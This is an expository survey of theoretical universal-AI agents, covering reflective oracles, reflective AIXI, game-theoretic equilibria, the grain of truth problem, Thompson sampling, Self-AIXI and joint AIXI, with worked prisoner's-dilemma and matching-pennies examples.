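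To predict the next bit after a string x, reflective Solomonoff induction draws a machine at random, with shorter machines more likely, and replaces it with its halting substitute. It accepts the substitute with probability equal to the substitute's chance of producing x, and otherwise starts again with a new draw. After accepting a substitute, it outputs the bit that the substitute produces after x.

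This procedure has the same effect as updating the weights by Bayes' theorem. Suppose there are only two machines, one with weight 3/4 that outputs random bits and one with weight 1/4 that always outputs 1. If the first two bits are both 1, the procedure accepts the first machine one time in four and the second every time. Their weights are then in the ratio 3 to 4, so the next bit is 1 with probability 3/7 × 1/2 + 4/7 = 11/14, or about 79%.

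The predictor consists only of coin flips, oracle calls and ordinary computation, so it is one of the machines it can draw. If its program has n bits, it has weight 2^−n in its own mixture, up to details of the coding. Ordinary Solomonoff induction cannot include itself in its mixture.

Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor report a theorem that the predictor's probabilities converge to the true ones in every environment that a machine with the oracle can produce. One such environment consults the oracle about the predictor and always outputs the bit to which the predictor assigns the lower probability. As with the contrary machine, the only consistent solution gives each bit a probability of 1/2. The predictor is right only half the time, although its probabilities are exactly correct.

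### Reflective AIXI

Reflective AIXI uses a mixture of this kind to predict how the environment will respond to its actions. It also needs a way to pick the better action without running the environment, which might contain another agent that is running an environment with the first agent in it. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano solve this for a single decision with one oracle call. Let V(1) and V(0) be the expected payoffs of two actions, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The agent constructs a machine E that outputs 1 with probability

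$$\frac{1+V(1)-V(0)}{2}$$

and takes the oracle's answer to the query (E, 1/2) as its action. If action 1 is better, the probability is above 1/2, so the oracle must return 1. If action 0 is better, the oracle must return 0. If the two tie, the oracle may return either, and neither choice is a mistake. An agent with more than two actions compares the first two, then compares the winner with the third, and so on. Because making an oracle call always takes finite time, other machines can safely include the agent as a component.

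When later steps count too, V contains the same alternating sums and maxima as AIXI's formula. With discounting, rewards far enough in the future make little difference, so a machine with the oracle can calculate V to any precision. Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor stated that such a machine can follow the optimal policy, and *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* proved it a year later.

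The agent is therefore a machine of the same kind as its hypotheses. Even so, the argument that Leike and Hutter used to show that no program computes AIXI does not lead to a contradiction here. Suppose that at each step an environment runs reflective AIXI's program alongside reflective AIXI and gives a reward of 1 if the two outputs differ. If the program outputs action 1 with probability a, taking action 1 is worth 1 − a and taking action 0 is worth a. E then outputs 1 with probability 1 − a, as the contrary machine does, so a is 1/2. It was a contradiction for AIXI to deviate from its own program, but reflective AIXI can do so half the time because the oracle draws a separate random answer for each run.

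### The copy game with a reflective oracle

In Yudkowsky's test, reflective AIXI can correctly represent its opponent as a second machine that runs the same program and consults the same oracle. Suppose it knows this and the payoffs. Divided by 5 to fit a scale from 0 to 1, the payoffs are 0.6 each for mutual cooperation, 0.4 each for mutual defection, 1 for a lone defector and 0 for a lone cooperator.

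The agent evaluates an action by modelling what it would cause. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano describe this as simulating the world with the output of the agent's own decision-making component replaced by 0 or 1. The copy's component stays as it is. Here 1 means defecting. Defecting yields 0.4 more than cooperating whatever the copy does, by the same dominance calculation that applied to AIXI, so E outputs 1 with probability (1 + 0.4)/2 = 0.7. The oracle must therefore return 1, and the agent defects. The copy makes the same calculation and defects too, so each gets 2 on the original scale.

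Reflective AIXI thus scores no better than AIXI in the single round, even though its hypotheses no longer have AIXI's flaw and it correctly predicts that its copy will defect. Any other oracle would give the same result, because 0.7 is above 1/2 and the oracle's answer is therefore fixed.

The result would change if the agent modeled its action as replacing the output signal in both machines at once, on the grounds that both run the same decision procedure. Cooperating would be worth 0.6 and defecting 0.4, so E would output 1 with probability (1 + 0.4 − 0.6)/2 = 0.4. The oracle would then have to return 0, and both agents would cooperate. The oracle works with either choice rule, and the agent defects because its designers gave it the causal one.

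A defender of the causal rule might still worry that the agent ignores evidence, since its own choice tells it something about its copy's. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano compare their construction with a condition that James Joyce and Allan Gibbard call self-ratification. An action meets this condition if it is still causally best once the agent treats its own choice of that action as evidence. Cooperating with a copy fails the condition, because an agent that learns it is about to cooperate can infer that its copy will too, and can then raise its payoff from 3 to 5 by defecting. Defecting meets the condition, because against a copy that defects the agent gets 2 for defecting and 0 for cooperating. The evidential choice rule uses the evidence differently and favours cooperation here.

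An inexperienced reflective AIXI that hasn't been told the moves are simultaneous might still cooperate, as AIXI might, because of the false hypothesis that its opponent copies its move.

### Nash equilibria from the oracle's answers

The single round is a special case of a general result by Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano. They consider any finite number of agents, each of which has two actions, uses the choice procedure described above, and models the others as ordinary parts of its world. They prove that the agents' probabilities of choosing each action form a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle meets its two conditions for the queries the agents make.

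The proof is short because the two definitions impose the same condition. In a Nash equilibrium with randomised moves, a player can randomise only between actions that are tied for best against what the others do, and must otherwise choose the best action with certainty. The oracle must follow the same rule when it returns an action. The prisoner's dilemma has only one equilibrium, mutual defection, so agents of this kind must defect in it.

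In matching pennies, the oracle's answers supply the randomness in the players' moves, so neither player needs its own random source. Suppose the second player chooses heads with probability h. The first player's machine E then outputs 1, meaning heads, with probability h, so the first player chooses heads if h is above 1/2 and tails if it is below. The second player wants the choices to differ, so it does the opposite of what the first player is more likely to do. Together the two players behave like the contrary machine, and their choices are consistent only if both choose heads with probability 1/2.

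An agent with a reflective oracle predicts its opponent's behaviour as it would a rock's or a cloud's, and nothing in its model marks the opponent as a player. Classical game theory reaches the same equilibria, but it starts from a list of players and treats them as a special kind of object.

Wyeth and colleagues extend the result to games with many steps. They prove that any computable game has strategies that machines with the oracle can follow and that are best responses to one another, even after moves that the players never make in equilibrium. In the game of dividing 10 points, AIXI could learn only from experience what its copy would accept. In an equilibrium of this stronger kind, the responder accepts any offer of at least 1 point, because refusing gives it nothing. The proposer can instead work this out before the first game, so it never has to offer more than 1. An offer of 0 leaves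 the responder indifferent, so the oracle determines how often the responder accepts. The proposer prefers to offer 0 if this happens more than 90% of the time.

The guarantee applies to agents that already know which game they are in and which programs the others run. Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor claim only that reflective AIXI "(roughly)" plays a Nash equilibrium once it has learned these facts. Whether it can learn them by playing is a further problem.

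### One oracle for all players

Many games have several equilibria, and the agents do not choose among them. Suppose two copies each pick A or B. They get 3 each if both pick A, 2 each if both pick B, and nothing if their picks differ. If the other picks A with probability a, then A is worth 3a and B is worth 2(1 − a), so A is better when a is above 0.4. This game has three equilibria: both always pick A, both always pick B, or each picks A 40% of the time, which gives them an average of only 1.2 each.

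Which of these happens depends on the oracle. Under an oracle that makes both agents pick B, each correctly predicts that the other will pick B, so it picks B too. Both would prefer the better outcome and know that they are identical, but neither can bring it about. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano prove that every equilibrium of a game with a finite table of rational payoffs has a reflective oracle that makes the agents play it.

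The forum post *strategy nonconvexity induced by a choice of potential oracles* describes an attempt to construct a "cooperative oracle", which would always select good equilibria. The post carries part of the existence proof over from strategies to oracles, but reports problems in building a true reflective oracle that would make agents play an arbitrary given solution. Even a successful construction would not help in the single-round prisoner's dilemma, where the only equilibrium is mutual defection.

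The agents have to share the oracle. A player's queries concern machines that run with that player's oracle, so if the opponent uses a different one, the player predicts a different opponent from the one it faces. In the game above, one player might expect A and the other B, and both would get nothing. Wyeth and colleagues call the shared oracle a critical assumption and find it hard to justify for players in general. They suggest, more speculatively, that it might be reasonable for members of a common culture or for the parts of a single mind. An agent that uses an oracle to predict its own future choices avoids the problem because it only needs to agree with itself.

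Two copies that share an oracle can still make different moves. Suppose each earns 1 if they pick different doors and nothing if they pick the same one. Deterministic copies with the same history always pick the same door and earn nothing. Two reflective AIXIs with the same history make the same query, so both choose a given door with the same probability, but the oracle answers them independently. The only consistent probability is 1/2, so they pick different doors half the time. Finney's point that copies cannot make different moves therefore does not hold for these agents when they are indifferent. In the prisoner's dilemma they are never indifferent, so their moves match.

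### How far a computer can approximate the oracle

No program computes a reflective oracle, but *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* proves that some reflective oracle is asymptotically computable, meaning an algorithm can approach it by a series of guesses.

The algorithm numbers all possible queries and builds the oracle in stages. At stage k it has tentative answer probabilities for only the first k queries, rounded to a grid that becomes finer at each stage. It runs the machines in these queries for k steps, using the tentative probabilities to answer their oracle calls, and stops any machine that makes a query outside the first k. If the outputs so far contradict a tentative answer, the algorithm rejects that set of answers and tries another. If no set works, it goes back a stage. Each stage has only finitely many sets to try, and the existence theorem guarantees that some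 path through all the stages never fails, so the answers at each stage eventually stop changing.

This result also explains why no machine can use reflective oracles to decide in general which programs halt. If a machine could, it could calculate this particular oracle's answer about the machine itself to any precision, instead of making a query and getting a random answer. It could then do the opposite with certainty, which would bring back the original contradiction. The oracle still gives an answer about a program that runs forever, but the answer doesn't show that the program never halts.

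Some reflective oracles are much harder to approximate. If a machine never outputs anything, its threshold q is unconstrained, so an oracle can use q to store any number, including one that no algorithm can approximate. Wyeth and colleagues note that for any probability distribution over sequences, there is a reflective oracle that lets a machine compute it. If the distribution is computable, any reflective oracle will do.

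With a suitable oracle, reflective AIXI is easier to approximate than AIXI, because the oracle removes the two obstacles that Leike and Hutter found. When actions are exactly tied, the oracle can return either one. If an environment might stop producing percepts, the oracle reassigns the missing probability to percepts, so every environment in the mixture continues forever. Wyeth and Hutter point out that reflective AIXI therefore has an algorithm that can be interrupted at any time to get a provisional action, and they call the approach excellent and perhaps underappreciated.

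Reassigning the missing probability makes the probabilities in the reflective mixture always add up to 1, so the agent lacks the built-in estimate of its risk of death that Martin and colleagues found in AIXI. It could still represent death as an endless run of blank percepts, but it would have to learn this like any other hypothesis.

Eventual convergence need not be fast, and Wyeth and Hutter regard the unlimited computation that reflective AIXI assumes as its main limitation. They find it unclear how such an agent would handle improving its own program, since an agent with unlimited computing power gains nothing from a faster one. Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor add that the real world contains no reflective oracles. A real program that predicts another will often be uncertain about mathematical facts, such as the output of a long calculation, because it has not had time to work them out.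 A reflective oracle answers such questions immediately for every machine that halts, apart from exact ties, so the theory does not describe how a program should reason before it knows the answers.

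## Learning to play against equally powerful agents

A reflective oracle lets an agent include equally powerful agents among its hypotheses, but the equilibrium results for such agents assume that the players already know the game and one another's programs. Players who still have to learn these may have no reason to play an equilibrium. Wyeth and colleagues give the example of rock, paper, scissors against an opponent who has usually chosen rock. A player who learns from experience will choose paper, although the equilibrium strategy is to pick each option a third of the time.

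### The grain of truth problem

Kalai and Lehrer (1993) proved in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* that such players can still end up close to an equilibrium. In their setting, the players repeat the same game forever. Each player knows their own payoffs, sees everyone's moves, and plays a best response to their beliefs about the others' strategies. They do not need to know the others' payoffs or assume that the others are rational. The one demanding condition is that each player's beliefs contain a grain of truth, meaning that they give a probability above zero to the strategies the others actually use.

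This condition limits how often a player can be surprised. Suppose a player gives a probability of 1/1000 to the deterministic strategy that the opponent is following. The player then gives the opponent's actual sequence of moves a probability of at least 1/1000, however long the game lasts. Every time the player gives the actual next move a probability of 1/2 or less, the probability of the whole sequence at least halves. Ten halvings would bring it below 1/1000, so this can happen at most nine times. Eventually each player predicts the others well and plays a best response to those predictions, which is roughly what a Nash equilibrium requires.

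The condition is hard to meet when all players reason this way, because each player's strategy is then a best response to beliefs about the others. Kalai and Lehrer's result therefore raises the grain of truth problem, which is to find a large class of strategies that also contains the best responses to beliefs over that class. A class that contains only the strategies of one equilibrium meets the requirement, but leaves the players nothing to learn. The class of all strategies doesn't work either, because it is uncountable, and no prior can give every member of an uncountable class a positive probability.

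### How tit for tat breaks a small class

In *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein give an example of a small class of strategies that works in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each strategy cooperates until a fixed round or until the opponent defects, whichever comes first, and then defects forever. The fixed round can be the first, so that the strategy always defects, or infinitely far away, so that it never defects first.

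Against such opponents, a player only has to decide when to stop cooperating. Once either player has defected, the opponent will defect forever, so the player should too. The best response is therefore another strategy in the class, whatever the player believes about the opponent's fixed round.

Suppose both players have cooperated so far and discount future rewards by a factor of 0.95 per round. The opponent will cooperate this round. With probability q, it will start defecting next round; otherwise, it will never defect first. With the payoffs used here, defecting now is worth 5 + 0.95 × 40 = 43. Cooperating until the opponent defects is worth 60 − 20.9q, so the player should cooperate if q is below about 81%.

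Adding tit for tat to the class breaks this arrangement. Suppose a player thinks it equally likely that the opponent plays tit for tat or is a member of the original class that starts defecting in round 10. The best plan is to cooperate for nine rounds, defect in round 10, and see what the opponent does in that round. If the opponent cooperated, it must be playing tit for tat, so the player should go back to cooperating, even though it then gets a payoff of 0 for one round. From round 10 onwards, this plan is worth about 49.6, compared with 49 for cooperating until the opponent defects and 41.5 for defecting forever.

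The enlarged class does not contain this plan, because its original members never return to cooperation after defecting and tit for tat never defects first. A player who follows the plan uses a strategy to which the opponent gives zero probability, so Kalai and Lehrer's theorem no longer applies. Adding the plan to the class would create new possible beliefs, whose best responses might again lie outside it.

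### A class that contains its own best responses

Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein solve the problem with a reflective oracle that all players share. The argument has four steps:

1. The class consists of every strategy that a program with coin flips and access to the oracle can follow. This includes tit for tat, the plan above, and all other computable strategies. Since all programs can be put in a list, a player can give each one some weight. The oracle fills in the missing probability of programs that might run forever, so every program on the list defines a complete strategy.
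2. A player who does not know the opponent's strategy can represent it by a weighted mixture of the whole list. The class contains a strategy that does the job of this mixture, since it gives every course of play at least the probability that the mixture does.
3. If the player combines the rules of a computable game with this mixture, the result is an environment that a machine with the oracle can simulate.
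4. As with reflective AIXI, a machine with the oracle can also act optimally in any such environment, so the best response to the mixture is in the class.

The second step is difficult because, to predict the next move, the player has to divide the probability of the history including that move by the probability of the history so far. With weights like AIXI's, a program can approximate both numbers only from below. As the estimate of the divisor rises, the quotient may fall, so the player cannot approximate the quotient from below. Wyeth and colleagues avoid this problem with a program that has access to its own code. The program queries the oracle for the probability that its own completed strategy gives to the history so far, and divides by the answer. Because the program never runs itself, the process does not go on forever.

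The players may weight the strategies differently. The class contains the best responses for every prior that a program can approximate from below.

### Known games

In 2016, Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein claimed that, with this class, Kalai and Lehrer's theorem immediately implies convergence in repeated games. They thought the players would have to know the game and know that all the others were Bayesian. In their 2025 paper, Wyeth and colleagues, including Leike and Taylor, write that the earlier paper did not correctly formulate this result or fully prove it. They supply a proof and show that players don't need to know the others are Bayesian.

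According to their theorem, if all players in a computable repeated game respond optimally to the mixture, their play eventually resembles that of an ε-Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain more than ε by changing only their own. This happens with probability 1 for every ε above zero, but the theorem gives no bound on how long it takes.

The theorem describes how the players actually play, but it does not guarantee that they are right about what would happen if they played differently. Suppose two players cooperate forever because each believes that the other would punish a single defection with permanent defection. Their play looks exactly like an equilibrium even if one of them would forgive a defection. The other could then gain by defecting, but never learns this because it always cooperates.

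Matching pennies is a puzzle for any such theorem because its only single-round equilibrium requires both players to randomise, but a Bayesian player always has a deterministic best response. That response may lie outside the class, which resolves the puzzle. A player who uses the oracle to choose between equally good actions will randomise, and the opponent can learn the probabilities but cannot predict the individual moves.

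This is also how the class avoids two earlier impossibility results, which Wyeth and colleagues discuss. John Nachbar proved that in many games no class of strategies can have four properties at once:

- The players learn to predict one another.
- The class stays the same under simple changes, such as swapping the names of two actions.
- Each player always has a nearly optimal response in the class.
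- For every randomised strategy in the class, there is a deterministic one that always takes an action to which the randomised strategy gives more than some minimum probability.

The class built on reflective oracles has the first three properties but not the fourth. In round t, one of its strategies queries the oracle for what the t-th program on the list would do, then does the opposite. Every deterministic strategy in the class is on the list, so this contrary strategy is certain to act differently from it in at least one round.

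Dean Foster and Peyton Young obtained the other result by changing the payoffs by small random amounts. Two actions then have zero chance of being worth exactly the same, so rational players never randomise. In a game like matching pennies, they therefore fail to learn to predict each other. Wyeth and colleagues answer that their setting does not allow payoffs to change by arbitrary real numbers, and that the oracle can create exact ties by how it completes programs that never choose a move. This answers the mathematical objection, but the players' randomisation then depends on ties created by their shared oracle.

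### Unlucky priors in unknown games

AIXI starts without knowing what game it is in, or even that there are other players. Even with a grain of truth, a Bayesian player in this situation may correctly predict everything that happens and still never discover that it could do better.

The reason is a construction from Leike and Hutter (2015), *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. They choose an arbitrary computable policy and add a hypothesis under which the world behaves normally while the agent follows the policy, but the reward is 0 forever once the agent deviates. They call a prior that gives this hypothesis a lot of weight "dogmatic". The hypothesis makes the same predictions as ordinary beliefs until the agent deviates, so following the policy never reduces its weight. An agent with this prior keeps following the policy unless it expects very little reward from doing so.

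Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein apply this to matching pennies, with a reward of 1 for winning a round and 0 for losing. The first player, who wins when the pennies match, repeats heads, heads, tails. The second always plays heads, so the first wins two thirds of the rounds and the second wins the rest. Either could win every round by responding to the other's pattern.

Suppose the second player assigns probability 5/6 to the hypothesis that deviating leads to a reward of 0 forever. Deviating is then worth at most 1/6 per round, even if it wins every round under all other hypotheses. Always playing heads is worth about 1/3, so the second player never deviates. The first player earns even more by following its pattern, so the same kind of belief can keep it from deviating. They play like this forever and never approach an equilibrium.

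Players who knew the game could not hold this belief. In matching pennies, a player who tosses a fair coin each round wins half the time against any opponent who moves without seeing the result, so no opponent could keep that player's reward at 0. The prior can cause lasting harm here because it also covers the rules of the game.

Leike and Hutter's result applies to AIXI in general. For any computable policy, there is a universal computer whose program lengths give AIXI a prior that makes it follow that policy as long as the expected reward is not too low. In prediction, by contrast, the choice of universal computer changes the number of errors by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI has no comparable guarantee for its actions.

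### Acting on one hypothesis at a time

An agent can escape an unlucky prior by exploring more than its expected reward justifies. Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, does this by acting on one hypothesis drawn at random from the agent's current beliefs. In the version studied by Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, the agent repeats three steps:

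1. It draws one environment, with probabilities equal to its current beliefs.
2. It follows the best policy for that environment until only a small fraction of its discounted future reward remains. With a discount factor of 0.95 and a fraction of 5%, this takes 59 rounds.
3. It updates its beliefs and draws again. Over time, it lowers the fraction, so it follows each draw for longer.

The agent needs to keep to one hypothesis for many rounds because some opportunities appear only after sustained effort. For instance, an opponent might start cooperating again only after the agent has cooperated for ten rounds.

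In the matching pennies example, the second player would draw the threatening hypothesis with probability 5/6. Suppose any other draw would lead it to try tails at some point. Then the chance that it has never tried tails after 20 draws is (5/6)^20, or about 2.6%. The first reward it wins after trying tails rules out the threatening hypothesis permanently.

Leike and colleagues prove that the expected difference between the agent's future reward and the best it could achieve from its current position shrinks to zero. The agent may still explore occasionally, but the probability that it is doing much worse than this best also shrinks to zero. Both results hold in every environment to which the agent assigns a probability above zero.

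The guarantee is relative to the best the agent can do from its current position, not to what it could have earned by acting differently earlier. If the threat had been real, a Thompson sampler would probably have deviated at some point and received 0 forever. It would then count as optimal under the theorem, because every policy would be equally good. To bound the total reward the agent loses, Leike and colleagues have to assume that it can recover from its mistakes.

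Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein use this theorem for their main result. From each player's point of view, the game and the other players form a single environment. If all the players use Thompson sampling and share a reflective oracle, this environment is in the class over which the player learns, so the single-agent theorem applies to each player. For every ε > 0, the probability that a player's strategy is within ε of a best response approaches 1, so the players approach an ε-Nash equilibrium. Their strategies are also asymptotically computable. The game does not have to consist of repeated rounds, and the players do not have to know that the others exist.

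This equilibrium is weaker than the one fully informed players reach, because players who learn from experience don't find out what would happen after moves that nobody makes.

Wyeth and colleagues found that the result also requires the weights of the hypotheses to add up to exactly 1. AIXI's usual weights add up to less than 1, and a program can approximate them only from below. This does little harm when an agent averages over hypotheses, but a Thompson sampler that uses these weights to draw a hypothesis may never finish. Wyeth and colleagues considered using the oracle to complete the weights, but could not tell whether the completed weights would add up to 1. The result still covers simpler priors, such as one that gives weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on to the programs on a list.

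*Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) applies similar reasoning to language models. It models them as agents that draw a hypothesis about the opponent's strategy from their beliefs and respond optimally to it. Under certain assumptions about learning, such agents eventually play close to a Nash equilibrium in infinitely repeated games. If they don't know their own payoffs, they can draw a hypothesis about those as well.

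### Equilibrium without cooperation

These theorems promise an equilibrium, but the repeated prisoner's dilemma has more than one. Suppose both players cooperate until the other defects and then defect forever. With a discount factor of γ, continuing to cooperate is worth 3/(1 − γ). Defecting earns 5 once and 2 in every later round. Cooperating is at least as good if

$$\frac{3}{1-\gamma}\ \ge\ 5+\frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

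which holds when γ is at least 2/3. The threshold depends on the payoffs. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein use 3/4 for mutual cooperation, 1/4 for mutual defection, 1 for a lone defector and 0 for a lone cooperator, which gives a threshold of 1/3.

If γ is below 2/3, no threat of punishment can make permanent cooperation an equilibrium. A player can always earn at least 2 per round by defecting, so no punishment can be harsher than permanent defection.

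Permanent defection by both players is an equilibrium at every γ. If one player will defect whatever the other does, cooperating in any round only lowers the other's payoff for that round from 2 to 0. When γ is high enough, it is also an equilibrium for the players to take turns defecting while the other cooperates, and to defect forever if either breaks the pattern. The table shows the values of three equilibria when γ is 0.95.

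| | Player who defects first when taking turns | Other player |
|---|---|---|
| **Both always cooperate** | 60 | 60 |
| **Take turns at defecting alone** | 51.3 | 48.7 |
| **Both always defect** | 40 | 40 |

The theorems don't single out permanent cooperation or permanent defection as the outcome. Which equilibrium the players reach depends on their priors, the oracle and what happens early in the game. To see the effect of the priors in the small class of strategies, suppose each player believes that the other either never defects first, with probability w, or always defects. Cooperating until the other player defects is worth 60w + 38(1 − w), and defecting forever is worth 43w + 40(1 − w). A player therefore starts by cooperating if w is above 2/19, or about 10.5%.

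If w is 20% for both players, both cooperate in the first round, rule out permanent defection and cooperate forever. If w is 5% for both, both defect from the first round on. If w is 20% for one player and 5% for the other, the player with 20% cooperates once and gets 0, and then both defect forever. In all three cases each player's beliefs contain a grain of truth, and play settles into a Nash equilibrium. Two exact copies have the same w, so they avoid the third case, but being copies does not raise w, so they still defect forever if it is 5%.

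Thompson sampling also leaves open whether the players end up cooperating. A player stuck in mutual defection may sample the hypothesis that the opponent would reciprocate cooperation, and try cooperating. If the opponent keeps defecting, the hypothesis loses weight and the player becomes less likely to try again.

Thompson sampling can remove one reason for exact copies to cooperate. The false copying hypothesis can lead two deterministic AIXIs to cooperate, but only as long as their moves match. Thompson samplers draw their hypotheses independently, so one copy may try cooperating while the other defects, and both then rule the hypothesis out.

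## Predicting one's own actions: Self-AIXI and joint AIXI

The agents so far predict the world and one another, but they calculate their own future actions instead of predicting them. An agent could also learn to predict its own actions from its past behavior, as it does with an opponent's. This self-model might supply what AIXI lacks in Yudkowsky's test, because the agent could also use it to predict its copy. Whether it helps depends on how the agent connects it to its model of the world. Self-AIXI keeps the two models separate, while joint AIXI merges them.

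### Self-AIXI

*Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) proposed Self-AIXI as an alternative to AIXI's exhaustive planning. AIXI searches every sequence of future actions before each move and then discards most of that work. Practical systems such as MuZero, a game-playing program, reduce this waste by learning to predict the moves their own search would select. Self-AIXI goes further by looking only one action ahead and predicting everything it will do after that.

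The agent has two mixtures. One is AIXI's mixture ξ over environments, which it updates on percepts. The other, ζ, is a mixture over policies, which it updates on its own actions, so a policy gains weight when it predicts an action better than the others do. Let Q(h, a) be the discounted reward that the agent expects if it takes action a after history h, then behaves as ζ predicts, in a world that behaves as ξ predicts. The rule is

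$$\pi_S(h)=\arg\max_a Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h,a)$$

AIXI's formula takes a maximum over actions at the current step and every later step, but Self-AIXI's takes one only at the current step. By the agent's own estimates, the action it chooses is at least as good as what ζ predicted. The agent then updates ζ on that action, so ζ's next prediction includes the improvement. Catt and colleagues tested computable approximations of both agents in five environments. The approximation of Self-AIXI did better in three and equally well in the other two.

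### When Self-AIXI catches up with AIXI

Catt and colleagues' main theorem compares Self-AIXI's value V with the highest value that any policy can have under ξ, which is AIXI's value by definition:

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[V^{*}_{\xi}(h_t)-V^{\pi_S}_{\xi}(h_t)\bigr]\to 0\quad\text{as } t\to\infty$$

Here h_t is the history up to step t, and the expectation is over the histories that Self-AIXI itself produces in any environment in its class. Self-AIXI therefore also inherits AIXI's faults. If an unlucky prior makes AIXI expect a bad outcome from deviating from some policy, the theorem doesn't guarantee that Self-AIXI will avoid the same error.

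The theorem rests on two assumptions. The first is that the class of policies that ζ mixes over includes Self-AIXI's own, so that Self-AIXI has a grain of truth about itself. Catt and colleagues left open which interesting classes meet this condition. Wyeth and colleagues show that their class, built on reflective oracles, does.

The second assumption concerns actions that the agent avoids. Suppose a task has two steps, the first with a reward of −1 and the second with a reward of 3. The agent can start the task again whenever it has finished or abandoned it, and it discounts by a factor of 0.95. AIXI plans to take the second step, so it values an attempt at −1 + 0.95 × 3 = 1.85 and starts. Self-AIXI uses ζ to predict whether it would finish. If ζ gives this a probability of 20%, an attempt is worth −1 + 0.95 × 0.6 = −0.43, and the agent never starts. It would in fact finish if it started,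 because the second step would then be the best single action, but ζ can't learn this from an agent that never starts.

Catt and colleagues exclude such traps by assuming that the agent is "sensible off-policy". Roughly, the agent's shortfall from the best possible value after actions it avoids must be less than 1/γ times (about 1.05 times here) its shortfall after actions it takes. In the example, the predicted behaviour falls short by about 20.4 after starting and 19.0 after not starting, a ratio of about 1.08, which is above the limit. Catt and colleagues conjecture that Self-AIXI meets the condition except in exotic cases. Wyeth and colleagues call the condition slightly unnatural and note that nobody has verified it for any pair of policy and environment classes.

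Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, call the assumptions unjustified and credit the criticism to Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*. To address this, they make Self-AIXI choose at random with a small probability τ at each step. In the example, it will eventually start the task by accident and finish it, and ζ will learn from this. They prove that such an agent eventually comes within some ε of the best possible value in its true environment, using the first assumption but not the second. The random actions reduce reward, so τ limits how small ε can be. For a related agent they introduce, which predicts its future reward directly without modelling the environment, their proof sets τ to at most ε(1 − γ)/10. With ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.95, that is at most one step in 2,000.

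### Why separate mixtures don't help against a copy

Self-AIXI gives each pair of a policy π and an environment ν a weight that is the product of their separate weights. The probability of a history is also a product, with π accounting for the actions and ν for the percepts. If the agent considers an action a, its updated weight for an environment is therefore

$$w(\nu\mid h,a)=\frac{w(\nu\mid h)\,\zeta(a\mid h)}{\sum_{\nu'}w(\nu'\mid h)\,\zeta(a\mid h)}=w(\nu\mid h)$$

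The factor ζ(a | h) cancels, so even a very surprising action tells the agent nothing about the world until the next percept arrives.

Suppose Self-AIXI has learned that it cooperates 90% of the time, and that its copy does too. When it considers defecting, it still expects the copy to cooperate with probability 90%. Its expected reward is therefore 2 higher if it defects, as it was for AIXI. In repeated play, the false copying hypothesis might still lead Self-AIXI to cooperate, but predicting its own actions gives it no further reason to do so.

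The two mixtures may contain the same program. If a decision procedure takes 100 bits to describe, Self-AIXI counts those bits once in its model of itself and again in its model of a world with a copy, so the pair has a weight of about 2^−200. A single program that stores the procedure once and runs it on both machines would need only slightly more than 100 bits. Wyeth and Hutter show that combining the separate mixtures into one distribution and then conditioning on the actions recovers AIXI's environment mixture, up to a constant factor.

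Self-AIXI's actions can still be evidence about its own later behaviour. In the two-step task, suppose ζ gives 20% weight to a diligent policy that always starts and finishes, and 80% to an idle policy that starts 5% of the time and never finishes. Given that the agent starts, the diligent policy's weight rises to 0.2/0.24, or about 83%, which makes starting worthwhile. Wyeth and colleagues point out that one equation in the 2023 paper omits this update, which would make Self-AIXI a causal reasoner about its next step. They think the omission was probably unintended. With the update, Self-AIXI treats its action as evidence about itself but not about anyone else.

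### Joint AIXI

Joint AIXI has one mixture, Solomonoff's distribution ξ_U over whole sequences of alternating actions and percepts. Its hypotheses take no actions as input. Each one has to predict the agent's actions as well as the world's responses. To evaluate an action, the agent conditions on it:

$$\xi_U(e\mid h,a)=\sum_i w_i(h,a)\,\nu_i(e\mid h,a),\qquad w_i(h,a)=\frac{w_i\,\nu_i(h,a)}{\xi_U(h,a)}$$

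Here ν_i is a hypothesis with initial weight w_i, and ν_i(h, a) is the probability it assigns to the history h followed by the action a. The weights now depend on the action under consideration, because hypotheses that gave that action a higher probability gain weight. Apart from this, joint AIXI maximises expected reward as AIXI does. Wyeth and Hutter describe the result as a kind of evidential decision theory.

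For the copy game, suppose joint AIXI has three hypotheses. In the first, with weight 40%, both machines run a procedure that cooperates. In the second, also with weight 40%, both run a procedure that defects. In the third, with weight 20%, two unrelated coin flips determine the moves. The agent's move doesn't affect the copy's move in any of them. But when the agent considers cooperating, it rules out the second hypothesis and the weight of the first rises to 80%, so it expects the copy to cooperate with probability 90%. This is above the threshold of 5/6, so the agent cooperates. The table compares this agent with one that has the same expectations about each player but keeps them in separate mixtures.

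| | Separate mixtures | Joint mixture |
|---|---|---|
| **Chance that the copy cooperates if the agent cooperates** | 50% | 90% |
| **Chance that the copy cooperates if the agent defects** | 50% | 10% |
| **Value of cooperating** | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| **Value of defecting** | 3.5 | 2.3 |

Joint AIXI would defect if the coin-flip hypothesis had a weight above 1/3. The example illustrates the choice rule, but Wyeth and Hutter prove nothing about the prisoner's dilemma itself. They also note that the rule is somewhat short-sighted, because it conditions on the current action but not on the agent's planned later actions.

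### An agent that its own hypotheses cannot predict

Joint AIXI's history includes its own actions, which it selects by maximising expected reward. This maximisation is harder to compute than any of the agent's hypotheses. Even in a simple environment, the history may therefore come from a process outside the hypothesis class, where Solomonoff's guarantee does not apply. Meulemans and colleagues trace the difficulty to conditioning. A program can approximate ξ_U from below, but this does not carry over to the probabilities conditioned on actions.

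Errors about actions can also spoil predictions about percepts. A hypothesis that predicts every percept correctly but treats the agent's actions as coin flips loses half its weight with every action. In AIXI's mixture, hypotheses receive the actions as input, so they lose no weight for failing to predict them.

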